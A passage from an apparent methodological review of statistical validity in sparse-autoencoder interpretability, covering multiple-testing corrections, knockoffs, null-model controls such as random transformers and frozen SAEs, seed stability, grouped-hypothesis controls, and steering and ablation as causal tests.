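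Whatever the format, the test should include hypotheses that ought to fail, such as descriptions of features with no trend or real hypotheses with the direction reversed. If many more than 5% of the trendless ones pass, something is wrong with the sampling or the analysis. The researchers should fix the list of hypotheses in advance, take one majority verdict from the three judges on each passage, and give every source the same number of passages. They should then repeat the test on a new training run with the same rewards, because only another run can show whether the agent develops the same habits again.

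## Testing thousands of features at once

The corrected judge test requires a short list of hypotheses, fixed in advance. To get one, an analyst usually has to search thousands of features for associations with the outcome. Several statistical methods limit false positives in such a search, but their guarantees apply to individual features, not to the labels and groups that the analyst usually wants to make claims about.

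### Bonferroni, Benjamini-Hochberg and k-FWER

In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) imagines an experiment with about 10,000 features, of which 100 respond to the treatment. Even if a researcher detects all 100 at the usual threshold of 0.05, about 83% of the significant results will be false positives.

To compare the corrections in this example, we can also assume that the tests are independent and that each real effect is four times its standard error on average.

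| Method | p-value threshold | Real effects found | Expected false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 98 | 495 |
| Bonferroni | 0.000005 | 29 | 0.05 |
| 5-FWER, simple rule | 0.000025 | 41 | 0.25 |
| 5-FWER, exact for independent tests | 0.0002 | 61 | 2 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, FDR of 5% | 0.00035 | 66 | 3.5 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the expected number of false positives at or below 0.05, so the probability of getting any is at most 5%, no matter how the features are correlated. But the researcher then misses 71 of the 100 real effects.

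The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the FDR the researcher is willing to accept. The $i$ smallest p-values count as discoveries. In the example, $i$ is about 70, which makes the threshold 70/10,000 × 0.05 = 0.00035. About 3.5 of the 70 discoveries are false, or 5%.

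This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation, but SAE features may be correlated in more complicated ways. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that dividing $q$ by $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$ makes the procedure valid for any correlation. With 10,000 tests, the divisor is about 9.8, and the researcher would find only about 40 of the real effects.

The k-familywise error rate (k-FWER) is the probability of $k$ or more false positives. The simplest way to control it is to multiply the Bonferroni threshold by $k$. With $k = 5$ at the 5% level, the expected number of false positives is at most 0.25. Five or more can therefore occur in at most 5% of studies, since a higher rate would push the average above 0.25. This rule is cautious. For independent tests, a threshold eight times higher gives the same guarantee.

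A researcher who controls the 5-FWER accepts up to four false positives, whether there are six discoveries or 600. Controlling the FDR allows more false positives as the number of discoveries grows, and limits only their average share of discoveries over many studies. When features are near-duplicates, individual studies can differ widely from the average. Suppose the 9,900 unaffected features are 990 features with ten copies each. At a threshold of 0.00035, the average is still about 3.5 false positives, but about 70% of studies would have none and the rest would have ten or more.

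Duplicates also reduce the benefit of a larger $k$, because a single accident produces ten false positives, which exceeds the allowance of four. But duplicates also mean fewer separate chances for an accident, so a researcher who knows about the copies can use a higher p-value threshold than Bonferroni. The researcher can account for both effects by estimating the correlations from the data.

### Carlson's framework

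Carlson tests thousands of features at once in a framework for analysing experiments and surveys, first drafted in October 2025 and revised in September 2026. The revised version runs each text through a Gemma model with an existing SAE. It uses binary pooling, so each feature is either 1 or 0 for each text. Because the SAE's makers trained it on other texts, the list of features doesn't depend on the data under study. But a treatment that makes people write longer answers could increase many features at once.

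Each feature gets its own null hypothesis, for example that the treatment doesn't change how often it fires. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if feature $j$ fires in text $i$, let $W_i$ be 1 if the writer received the treatment, and let $\pi$ be the probability of receiving it. The software computes

$$X_{ij} = \frac{W_i - \pi}{\pi(1-\pi)}\,Y_{ij}, \qquad T_j = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar{X}_j}{\hat{\sigma}_j}$$

When half the writers receive the treatment, $X_{ij}$ is +2 if the feature fires in a treated text, −2 if it fires in a control text, and 0 if it doesn't fire. The average $\bar{X}_j$ estimates how much more often the feature fires in treated texts than in control texts, and $T_j$ is that average divided by its standard error.

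This test is unlikely to detect rare features. Even if all $m$ texts in which a feature fires are treated, $T_j$ is only about $\sqrt{m}$, so the feature has to fire in at least 16 texts for $T_j$ to reach 4.

To see how large the statistics can get by chance, Carlson uses a bootstrap, which simulates new samples from the existing data. In each round, the software draws a random number $\xi_i$ for every text from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes

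$$T_j^{*} = \frac{1}{\hat{\sigma}_j\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\,(X_{ij} - \bar{X}_j)$$

No feature has a real effect in these simulated statistics, but all the features in a text share the same $\xi_i$, so features that tend to fire together still have correlated statistics. The software records the $k$-th largest absolute value in each round and takes the 95th percentile over all rounds as the critical value. Any feature whose real statistic exceeds this value counts as a discovery.

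Romano and Wolf's step-down procedure can then find more discoveries. The researcher sets aside the features already discovered and computes a new critical value for the rest, which is often lower because there are fewer of them. With $k = 5$, however, up to four of the discoveries may be false. The researcher therefore has to compute the value with four discoveries put back, repeat this for every possible choice of four, and use the highest result. With 162 discoveries, there are about 28 million choices. A faster version puts back only the four weakest discoveries, but its guarantee also requires the real effects to be large enough to distinguish clearly from noise. Carlson's simplified version of the algorithm stops after the first step.

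Carlson proves that the step-down procedure controls the k-FWER even when features far outnumber texts. The proof assumes large samples and a fixed $k$, so it doesn't establish how accurate the error rate is in a small study.

A language model, Claude Sonnet, writes labels only after the tests, and only for the discoveries. It bases each label on the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, then reads held-out texts and judges whether each one fits the label. The label's score is the share of texts on which this judgment matches whether the feature fired. Carlson's first draft left this scoring to future work.

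### Re-analysing economics experiments

Andre and colleagues had studied how people explain inflation. They showed some participants an expert's account that blamed pent-up demand after the pandemic. The next day, they asked all participants to explain inflation in their own words. They coded the answers by hand and found that mentions of pent-up demand were 37.8 percentage points more common among those shown the account, while mentions of the energy crisis were 7.9 points less common.

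Carlson tested 5,420 features on 758 of these answers and made 162 discoveries while controlling the 5-FWER. One feature, labeled "words like 'consumer,' 'demand,' 'spending'", increased by nearly as much as the hand-coded category. No feature about energy decreased, but several about the war in Ukraine and international actors did. Carlson suggests the account made people think less about global causes in general, rather than about energy in particular.

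The number of discoveries depended heavily on $k$ in the other experiments:

| Experiment | Texts | Features | Discoveries, FWER | Discoveries, 5-FWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert account of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Reading news about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Explaining a political opinion | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Writing emails with ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

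In the first experiment, the ordinary Bonferroni correction gave 97 discoveries, so the bootstrap added only nine. Allowing up to four false positives added another 56. For the news experiment, Carlson infers informally that at least 13 of the 17 discoveries are real, because five or more false ones would be unlikely.

Several discoveries can reflect the same finding. In the email experiment, three features responded to the phrase "I hope this email finds you well", and another responded to "finds" and "found", so one stock sentence may account for four of the 128 discoveries. The normal approximation behind the guarantee is harder to trust with only 138 emails. For the political experiment, Carlson reports that placebo tests, which check for effects where there should be none, supported the guarantee even for $k$ above 1,700.

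The choice of SAE matters too. Carlson's first draft reported 818 discoveries in survey answers about the causes of inflation. The revised version, which used a different SAE and fewer answers, reports 186. These counts mean little because the null hypothesis was that a feature never fires, and a single activation disproves that. The estimated frequencies are more useful. Both versions found that many respondents expressed uncertainty, which the original researchers had not coded.

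Carlson calls a label well interpreted if its accuracy is above 0.75. At least 71 labels from the first experiment passed, counted after Carlson merged similar ones for display. But because this is plain accuracy, not balanced accuracy, a label for a feature that rarely fires would pass even if the scorer always answered "no". The scores are also imprecise. Carlson held out 15% of the answers, about 134, so a measured accuracy of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.82. In the email experiment, with about 35 held-out texts, the interval would be 0.61 to 0.89.

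### Why a significant feature doesn't confirm its label

One of Carlson's new discoveries is a feature labeled "words expressing greed, excess desire, or entitlement", which fired more often in the treated group. Many people who aren't experts blame inflation on greed, and Carlson suggests that the expert's account had reinforced this belief. But the account was about people who wanted to spend their savings. Answers that repeated it might mention a strong desire to buy things, which could also activate the feature. These invented numbers show what could happen if no answer mentions both:

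| Share of answers | Control | Treated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire to buy things | 8% | 22% | +14 points |
| Greed | 12% | 10% | −2 points |
| Feature fires on either | 20% | 32% | +12 points |

The feature fires more often in treated answers, so rejecting its null hypothesis is correct. But if the explainer shortens the label to "greed", the hypothesis has the wrong direction. A held-out test of the label's accuracy might not reveal the problem. With equal groups, a perfect scorer would disagree with the feature only on the 15% of answers about wanting to buy things, so the label's accuracy would be 85%, well above Carlson's cut-off.

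We can calculate how accurate a label has to be to rule this out. Let $\theta_{\text{feature}}$ be the difference between the groups in how often the feature fires, and $\theta_{\text{label}}$ the difference in how often the scorer says that the label applies. If the groups are equal in size and the label's accuracy is $a$, then

$$|\theta_{\text{label}} - \theta_{\text{feature}}| \le 2(1-a)$$

because the two measures can differ only on texts where the scorer and the feature disagree. At an accuracy of 0.75, they could differ by up to 50 percentage points. For a feature that rises by 12 points, the accuracy has to exceed 94% to guarantee that the label rises as well. Most labels will track their features better than this worst case, but the accuracy score alone doesn't show which ones do.

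A direct test would compare the scorer's answers about the label for treated texts with its answers for control texts, much as Movva and colleagues do in the held-out test for HypotheSAEs. The scorer's errors could still bias the result.

The main reason not to start with such a test is the number of judgments it requires. To annotate about 890 answers for all 5,420 features, a language model would have to make 4.8 million judgments, compared with about 144,000 for the 162 discoveries. Activations are available for every feature once the reader model has processed the texts, so it makes sense to search with activations and confirm with annotations. Carlson already has the scorer's answers for the held-out texts, but 134 answers are too few to confirm most effects, because a 12-point difference would be only about 1.6 standard errors.

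### Synthetic copies as controls

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the FDR without using p-values. The method gives every feature a knockoff, a synthetic copy that acts as its control. It generates the copies from the features without using the outcome. Swapping any feature with its copy should leave the joint distribution of the features and copies unchanged. A copy therefore has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but adds no information about the outcome.

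Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and an SAE with 32,768 features for Pythia-70M, a small open model. The method needs more texts than features to estimate the correlations, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. They were selected without using the sentiment labels, so the selection couldn't favour features that matched the labels by luck. But it excluded over 98% of the SAE's features, including many rare ones.

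A logistic regression with a lasso penalty then predicted sentiment from the 512 features and their 512 copies together. Each feature's score is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its copy's coefficient:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, the regression has no reason to prefer it to its copy, and $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive scores are due to luck. For a target FDR of $q$, the method selects features with scores of at least $\tau$, the smallest $t$ for which

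$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features passed. The ratio had to be below 0.1, so at most 11 features had scores of −0.158 or lower. Under this rule, the method selects either at least ten features or none, so it would miss an outcome that depended on only three features.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The method doesn't support the 75% figure, because it limits false positives but not missed effects. It also tests whether a feature adds information beyond all the others. If two nearly identical features both respond to praise, neither adds much once the other is in the regression, and the method may select neither.

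Other results in the paper are weaker evidence than they appear. The selected features' average score was 5.4 times the average absolute score of the rest, but any method that selects the highest scores will produce a gap between the two groups. Selecting the top quarter of random, normally distributed scores would give a ratio of about 2. Enkhbayar also interprets strongly negative scores as signs of misleading features, although the method assumes that such scores arise by chance.

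### Sparse activations and the Gaussian assumption

In principle, knockoffs don't require normally distributed features, but the researcher has to know the features' joint distribution to copy it. Enkhbayar approximates it with a Gaussian (normal) distribution. The software shifts each feature's values according to the estimated correlations and adds normally distributed noise, so that the copies match the originals' averages, variances and correlations. Enkhbayar acknowledges this approximation in the paper's abstract, but claims in its list of contributions a guarantee that needs no assumption of normality.

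SAE activations are far from normally distributed. Feature 26,371, which had the third-highest score, fired on 5.2% of the sentences and was exactly zero on the rest. Its copy is almost never exactly zero and is often negative, which an SAE activation can't be. The guarantee requires the original and the copy to be interchangeable, but their values make them easy to tell apart.

This can lead to false discoveries. Suppose a review tends to be positive only when feature A is above 3, and feature B fires exactly when A is above 3. B adds no information beyond A, so it should count as a null feature. But the regression fits A's effect as a straight line, and B helps it represent the jump at 3. B's copy has the same correlation with A as B does, but it doesn't switch on at 3. B will therefore improve the fit more than its copy does, and $W_B$ will tend to be positive.

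Near-duplicate features cause a different problem. Enkhbayar's construction makes all the copies differ from their originals by the same amount, and a single pair of near-duplicates can force that amount to be very small. Every feature is then hard to distinguish from its copy in the regression, which makes real effects harder to find.

To measure how much these problems matter in practice, a researcher could keep the real activations, generate artificial sentiment labels from 50 chosen features, and count how many of the selected features are outside the 50. Repeating this several hundred times would show whether the FDR stays near 10%. Enkhbayar reports no such check, so 10% is a target rather than an established error rate. The copies also contain random noise, and the published result comes from a single random seed, so another set of copies might lead to a somewhat different selection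 of features.

### What grouping does to the guarantees

If an analyst controls the k-FWER among features and then has a language model group the discoveries into themes, the groups keep some protection against false discoveries. With $k = 5$, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than four of the discoveries are false. If so, any group of 12 discoveries contains at least eight real ones, no matter how the language model chose them. A group of four, the size of the Napoleon Meta-Feature, has no such protection because all four could be false.

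The FDR gives no comparable guarantee for groups. Among 200 discoveries with an FDR of 5%, about ten are false on average. If those ten are near-duplicates that rose together by chance, they will probably have similar labels, and the language model will probably put them in the same theme. One theme could be entirely false even though 95% of the discoveries are real.

The analyst could instead test each group as a whole. With 500 groups in place of 10,000 features, the Bonferroni threshold rises from 0.000005 to 0.0001. A group can also reveal an effect that is too weak to detect in its members. If each of $g$ features has a test statistic of $T$ and every pair of statistics has a correlation of $\rho$, the statistic for their standardised average is

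$$T_{\text{group}} = \frac{g\,T}{\sqrt{g + g(g-1)\rho}}$$

Four independent features, each with a statistic of 2, give a group statistic of 4. If each pair of features instead has a correlation of 0.9, the group statistic is only 2.08, because near-duplicates add almost no evidence.

The test is valid only if the analyst forms the groups without using the outcome in the data being tested. One way is to group features by their existing labels, as Carlson does on a small scale by merging features with identical published descriptions before running any tests. Clustering features by how often they fire together also keeps the test valid if the clustering ignores the outcome.

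If an analyst groups features because they rise with the outcome and then tests the groups on the same data, noise can look very convincing. Suppose none of 10,000 independent features has a real effect, and the analyst keeps the 200 with the strongest upward trends. Their test statistics will average about 2.4. A group of four typical features from this set will have a statistic of about 4.8 and a p-value of about 0.0000013. This would pass a Bonferroni correction for all 10,000 features, even though the group's expected statistic on new data is zero.

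Even a valid group test doesn't show that every feature in the group changed or that the group's label is accurate. One strong feature can make the average significant while the other three don't change. Enkhbayar suggests that future work select groups first and then test the features within them. This could show which features changed, but the analyst would still have to test the label.

### Splitting the sample

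Sample splitting is the simplest way to test a group that a language model has formed. The analyst uses a random half of the data to select features, group them and write the hypotheses, then tests the hypotheses on the held-out half. The Bonferroni correction then has to cover only the final hypotheses, as in HypotheSAEs.

Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for each stage. An effect of four standard errors in the full data is about 2.8 standard errors in each half. If it is among 20 hypotheses listed from the first half, it has a 42% chance of passing the test on the second. In the earlier example, the same effect had a 29% chance of passing a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 features on the full data. Splitting can therefore detect more effects, but only if the first half is large enough to put the right hypotheses on the list.

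The halves also have to be independent. Passages from the same conversation should go in the same half, as should games that share a starting position. In the Diplomacy study, both halves would come from the same training run even if the data were split by game, so they would not be fully independent.

Swapping the halves and combining the results may not recover the lost data. Carlson warns against this for labels, because an explainer that reads different texts may write a different label for the same feature. Groups have the same problem. If one half produces a theme about imperial language and the other a theme about formal diplomacy, the analyst has two hypotheses, each tested only once.

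Carlson tests features on 85% of the first experiment's answers and uses the other 15% only to measure how well the labels match the features. To test grouped hypotheses, the analyst would need a larger held-out set. A language model would judge whether each text in that set fits the group's label, and the final test would compare those judgments with the outcome. If the analyst rewrites a hypothesis because it failed, the new version needs new data.

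## Random models and random dictionaries as controls

Corrections and held-out data limit false associations, but they don't show whether a finding depends on anything the reader model has learned, or how easily a language model finds a theme in unrelated features. Researchers can check by running the same pipeline on a null model, which resembles the real system but lacks what they are looking for. If the findings are much the same for both, they aren't evidence of anything specific to the real system.

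### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted emotional situations. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that research on neural networks faces a harder version of the same problem. The paper treats a claim about how a network works as a statistical estimate from a limited sample of the network's activity. It argues that researchers should therefore report the claim's uncertainty and test it against null models.

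They demonstrate this with BERT, an early language model. They ran 1,000 sentences from film reviews through it and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict from one layer's activations whether a sentence was positive or negative. Then they did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. If $T$ is the probe's accuracy on the real model and $T_b$ its accuracy on random copy $b$, the p-value for $B$ copies is

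$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The probe did much better than guessing at every layer of the real model, but it did not do significantly better than on the random copies at any layer.

The probe really could predict sentiment, so correcting for multiple tests wouldn't change this result. Even in a random network, words like "wonderful" and "boring" produce different activations that a probe can learn to tell apart. Better-than-chance accuracy therefore shows only that the activations contain information about sentiment. To show that training made this information easier to extract, the probe has to do better on the trained model than on the random copies. When Méloux and colleagues repeated the test with parts of speech, it did so only in the middle layers.

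### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this kind of control to SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the ordinary version of each model and on three random versions:

- One had random numbers in place of all its weights, with the same mean and variance as the originals.
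- Another was similar but kept the original token embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token.
- The last had the weights that the model started with before any training.

They also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so the same token was represented differently each time it appeared. They expected labels for this version to do no better than chance.

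Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and then took the fuzzing test. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the noise version scored close to chance. This suggests that the label-free cues Chen found can't explain the high scores, since they should have raised the noise version's score too.

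Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Language is already sparse, because most words and concepts appear in only a small share of texts, and a random network may preserve this sparsity as it transforms the embeddings. Random networks may also make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues found some support for both in experiments with small artificial networks, but did not determine which matters more.

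Features from the random networks mostly fired on one token or a few, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when a feature's activity is concentrated on a few tokens. In the trained models, but not the random ones, entropy rose in later layers, where we would expect more abstract features. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels well.

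An explainer can give an abstract label to a feature that fires on a single token. One feature from a random network fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The explainer labeled it "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". If an agent only began mentioning Tony Stark more often, an analyst who trusted this label might report that the agent had become more interested in authority.

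### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized part of the SAE instead. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. With a frozen decoder, the feature directions stay at their random starting values. With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine when each feature fires stay random, and training adjusts only the threshold and the decoder.

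They had GPT-4o-mini label 200 random features from each SAE. It then used each label to judge whether the feature fired on 100 passages, half of which activated it. For one common design, the ordinary SAE scored 0.90 on average and the soft-frozen version 0.88. The researchers also measured how much of the variation in activations each SAE could reconstruct, how well its best one or five features identified a known concept, and how cleanly changing its features edited a fact in the model's output:

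| Version | Variation reconstructed | Concept, one feature | Concept, five features | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match ordinary SAEs, so these measures can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. But the figures in their abstract come from different versions. The frozen decoder came closest to the ordinary SAE on single concepts, the soft-frozen decoder came closest on editing, and no restricted version matched the ordinary SAE on everything. Across three layers and two SAE designs, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on single concepts and editing, even with only three training runs of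 each kind.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds, because training can still move a feature a long way towards something meaningful. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting value. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder can also learn freely.

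The frozen encoder is the most relevant control for an analyst who uses features to describe texts, because labels describe when features fire, which the encoder determines. Only about 30% of the features with a frozen encoder had label scores above 0.7. The ordinary SAE averaged 0.90, so at least two thirds of its features must have scored above 0.7. Training the encoder therefore made features easier to label.

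Korznikov and colleagues also consider whether SAEs might learn concepts in groups of features instead of individual ones. They argue against this because the best restricted version came within 3% to 8% of the ordinary SAE even with five features. But in five of the six comparisons, the gap was larger with five features than with one. This is weak evidence that training helps more when an analyst combines features, although the researchers chose features that predicted a known concept instead of having a language model group them.

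In a separate experiment, the researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and almost all of the recovered ones were common. The fourth design recovered 43%. If SAEs trained on real models behave similarly, a rare behaviour may have no feature of its own, even if the SAE reconstructs activations well overall.

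### The same data with a different seed

The dictionary also depends on the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, and counted it as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. For a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and about 35% still had no match after they trained eight more SAEs.

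Unshared features were harder to label on average, but some had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its match in the other SAE, with a similarity of only 0.10, fired on characters inside longer words. An analyst using the other SAE might never see a hypothesis about those citations.

Suppose a group has four features, and each has a 30% chance of appearing in a second SAE. If those chances are independent, all four will reappear less than 1% of the time, and on average 1.2 of them will. But in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, and found that a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing on average. At that rate, all four would reappear 32% of the time. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap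 less, so the SAE of 262,000 features in the Diplomacy study may be closer to the lower figure, but neither team tested it.

Most features in the GPT-2 SAEs appeared in nearly every run or in almost none, which the average doesn't show. The unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels more often described word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. A group of features about bargaining or threats may therefore be more stable than one about garbled text.

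A theme could also reappear in another SAE even if its features don't. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs, taken together, cover much the same region of activation space. Two SAEs can divide the same concepts in different ways. One might have separate features for royal titles and for France, while another has features for French royalty and for other royalty. But the shared region is large, with an effective size of about 60% of the dimensions in the space, so the overlap makes it plausible that a particular group of four features will reappear in another form but doesn't show that it will.

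### Features as tags for text

An analyst who uses a reader model to study texts could reply that much of this doesn't matter for their purpose. If a feature fires on apologies and little else, the analyst can use it to count apologies, even if the reader model doesn't use that feature in its own computation or another SAE would have divided apologies differently. Paulo and Belrose's conclusion is compatible with this, since they recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" instead of a complete list of what the model uses.

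This reply works for claims that the label describes the feature, that the feature's association with the outcome is real, and that the hypothesis helps someone predict the outcome. Researchers can test all three on texts without knowing how the reader model works, but they still have to run the tests, and the "Stark" label would fail.

The reply doesn't support claims about what the reader model or the agent represents, or about what causes the agent's behaviour.

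It also doesn't show that the analyst needed a trained reader model. Features from a random network can respond to a single word, so they could probably reveal that the Diplomacy agent writes "empire" more often, but counting words would show this too, with much less computation. Random features would be much less likely to detect that the agent speaks as an emperor when it does so in many different phrases. An analyst could run the whole pipeline with a randomised reader model and see which hypotheses still appear. Those hypotheses might be true, but they wouldn't justify using an SAE on a large model.

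Movva and colleagues got fewer significant hypotheses and less accurate labels without the SAE, so it was useful at least in HypotheSAEs, whether or not its features were the "true" ones.

Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their framework when its purpose is to generate hypotheses. That exemption covers a list of candidate themes, but not a claim that 90% of the themes are significant. They also point out that a method can pass a test of practical usefulness and still produce spurious findings if nobody has compared it with a null.

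### Controls for grouped hypotheses

Grouping needs its own controls because a language model can find a theme in almost any list. Yan and colleagues don't report how often their grouping prompt would produce convincing themes from noise. Four controls would help measure this rate.

To shuffle the target variable, the hotel analyst randomly reassigns the numbers of the 20 training steps, so that the transcripts from step 3 might count as step 17, and repeats everything from feature selection to the final test. All the transcripts from a step, including the held-out ones, should get the same new number, because they come from the same version of the assistant and share its quirks. The reader model doesn't have to process the texts again, so the extra work is mostly in labelling, grouping and judging.

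A prompt like the one in the Diplomacy study returns at least four themes every time, so the analyst should compare the number of themes that pass the final test. Suppose six of eight real themes pass. If none of 20 shuffled runs has six or more themes that pass, the formula that Méloux and colleagues use gives a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. If one run does, the p-value is 2/21, or 0.095.

This control would also have exposed the problem with the Diplomacy judge test, because many themes from shuffled data would probably have passed it. Carlson's placebo tests are a similar control for individual features, but not for themes that a language model writes.

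Shuffling the data can't rule out that a behavior arose by accident in this one training run, because an accidental behavior can also produce a smooth trend that shuffled data rarely match.

The analyst can run the grouping prompt on randomly chosen features with invented directions. These features should match the real candidates in how often they fire and how interesting the explainer rated them. People then rate the coherence of the resulting themes and the real ones, without knowing which are which. If both sets seem equally coherent, coherence isn't evidence that the features belong together.

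The analyst could also hide random features among the real candidates. For example, if the language model puts 15 of 20 real features and 14 of 20 random ones into themes, it is grouping random features almost as readily as real ones. Some random features may fit a theme's meaning, so this tests whether being grouped is evidence of a trend, not whether the labels are similar.

In the shuffled-label control, the analyst swaps the features' labels before grouping but keeps their real trends. The resulting themes will read just as well as those from the correct labels, so the analyst compares how well each set predicts the outcome on held-out texts. If the two sets do about equally well, the labels weren't contributing much.

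The swap has to include features with no trend. If "formal apologies" and "offering to make amends" both rise during training, swapping their labels leaves both statements true. The group would pass the test, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the labels didn't matter.

The analyst can repeat the pipeline with another SAE and check whether the same themes return by comparing how active the old and new feature groups are in each transcript. This is a better test than matching individual features, which can miss a returning theme if the new SAE divides the concepts differently. It is also better than comparing the themes' names, which can produce false matches because a language model may use the same name for different things.

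The analyst has to make this comparison among transcripts from the same training step. Both groups were chosen because they change during training, so their activity will be correlated over the whole run even if one responds to apologies and the other to room prices. If the transcripts within a step that score high for one group also score high for the other, the two groups probably respond to something similar.

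Researchers who study the model itself may need a different test. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched features have similar directions and how many pass a test of their effect on the output.

The second SAE should be trained from a different seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope suite used the same seed, so agreement between those SAEs may partly reflect their shared starting weights. Yan and colleagues tried five SAEs from different layers and models, but they compared how many hypotheses passed the judge test, not whether the same themes recurred. Even if the themes did recur, both SAEs would have been run on the same transcripts, so an accidental trend in those transcripts could appear in both.

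## Whether a feature that predicts a behaviour also changes it

A theme can reappear when the analysis is repeated with new transcripts and a new SAE, and still be a by-product of something else. For example, if only refunds earned reward, the hotel assistant's apologies would be a by-product. If apologies and refunds always occur together, more transcripts won't separate their effects. The analyst has to change one of them and see what happens to the outcome.

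### Steering and ablation

When a feature belongs to the model that produced the behaviour, researchers can change it while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction $d_j$ to the activation $x$, and ablation subtracts the feature's own contribution:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + c\,d_j, \qquad x_{\text{ablated}} = x - z_j\,d_j$$

Here $c$ sets the strength of the steering and $z_j$ is the feature's value on that token. The rest of the model then computes its output from the altered activation. Ablation shows whether the output on a given text depends on the feature, while steering shows how increasing the feature changes the output, including on texts where the feature was inactive and ablation would change nothing.

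### What observation leaves open

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that the statistics researchers use to find features, such as correlations, do not in general determine what an intervention would do. Ordinary texts only show how a model responds to the combinations of activations that occur in them, and an intervention usually creates a combination that ordinary texts don't produce.

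Suppose a model has one feature for apologies and one for refunds, and the two always have the same value. The model's score for offering a discount always equals that value too. At least three rules fit these observations:

| Rule for the score | Both features at 0 | Both at 2 | Apologies raised to 3, refunds at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologies | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Refunds | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 × refunds − 2 × apologies | 0 | 2 | 0 |

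The rules give the same score on every observed text, so no statistic computed from those texts can distinguish them. But steering the apology feature up by 1 changes the score by +1, 0 or −2, depending on the rule, so we can't infer even the direction of the effect from the observed texts.

In Guo and colleagues' data, over 99.9% of a typical steering change lay in directions along which the observed prompts did not differ. This is partly because they compared prompts in groups of at most 11, which can differ in at most ten dimensions, while each token's activation had 768 to 4,096 dimensions.

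### Predicting an intervention from the gradient

A researcher who has the model's weights can do better by computing the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each number in the activation changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the planned change predicts the effect of an intervention:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta^{\top}\,\nabla F\bigr]$$

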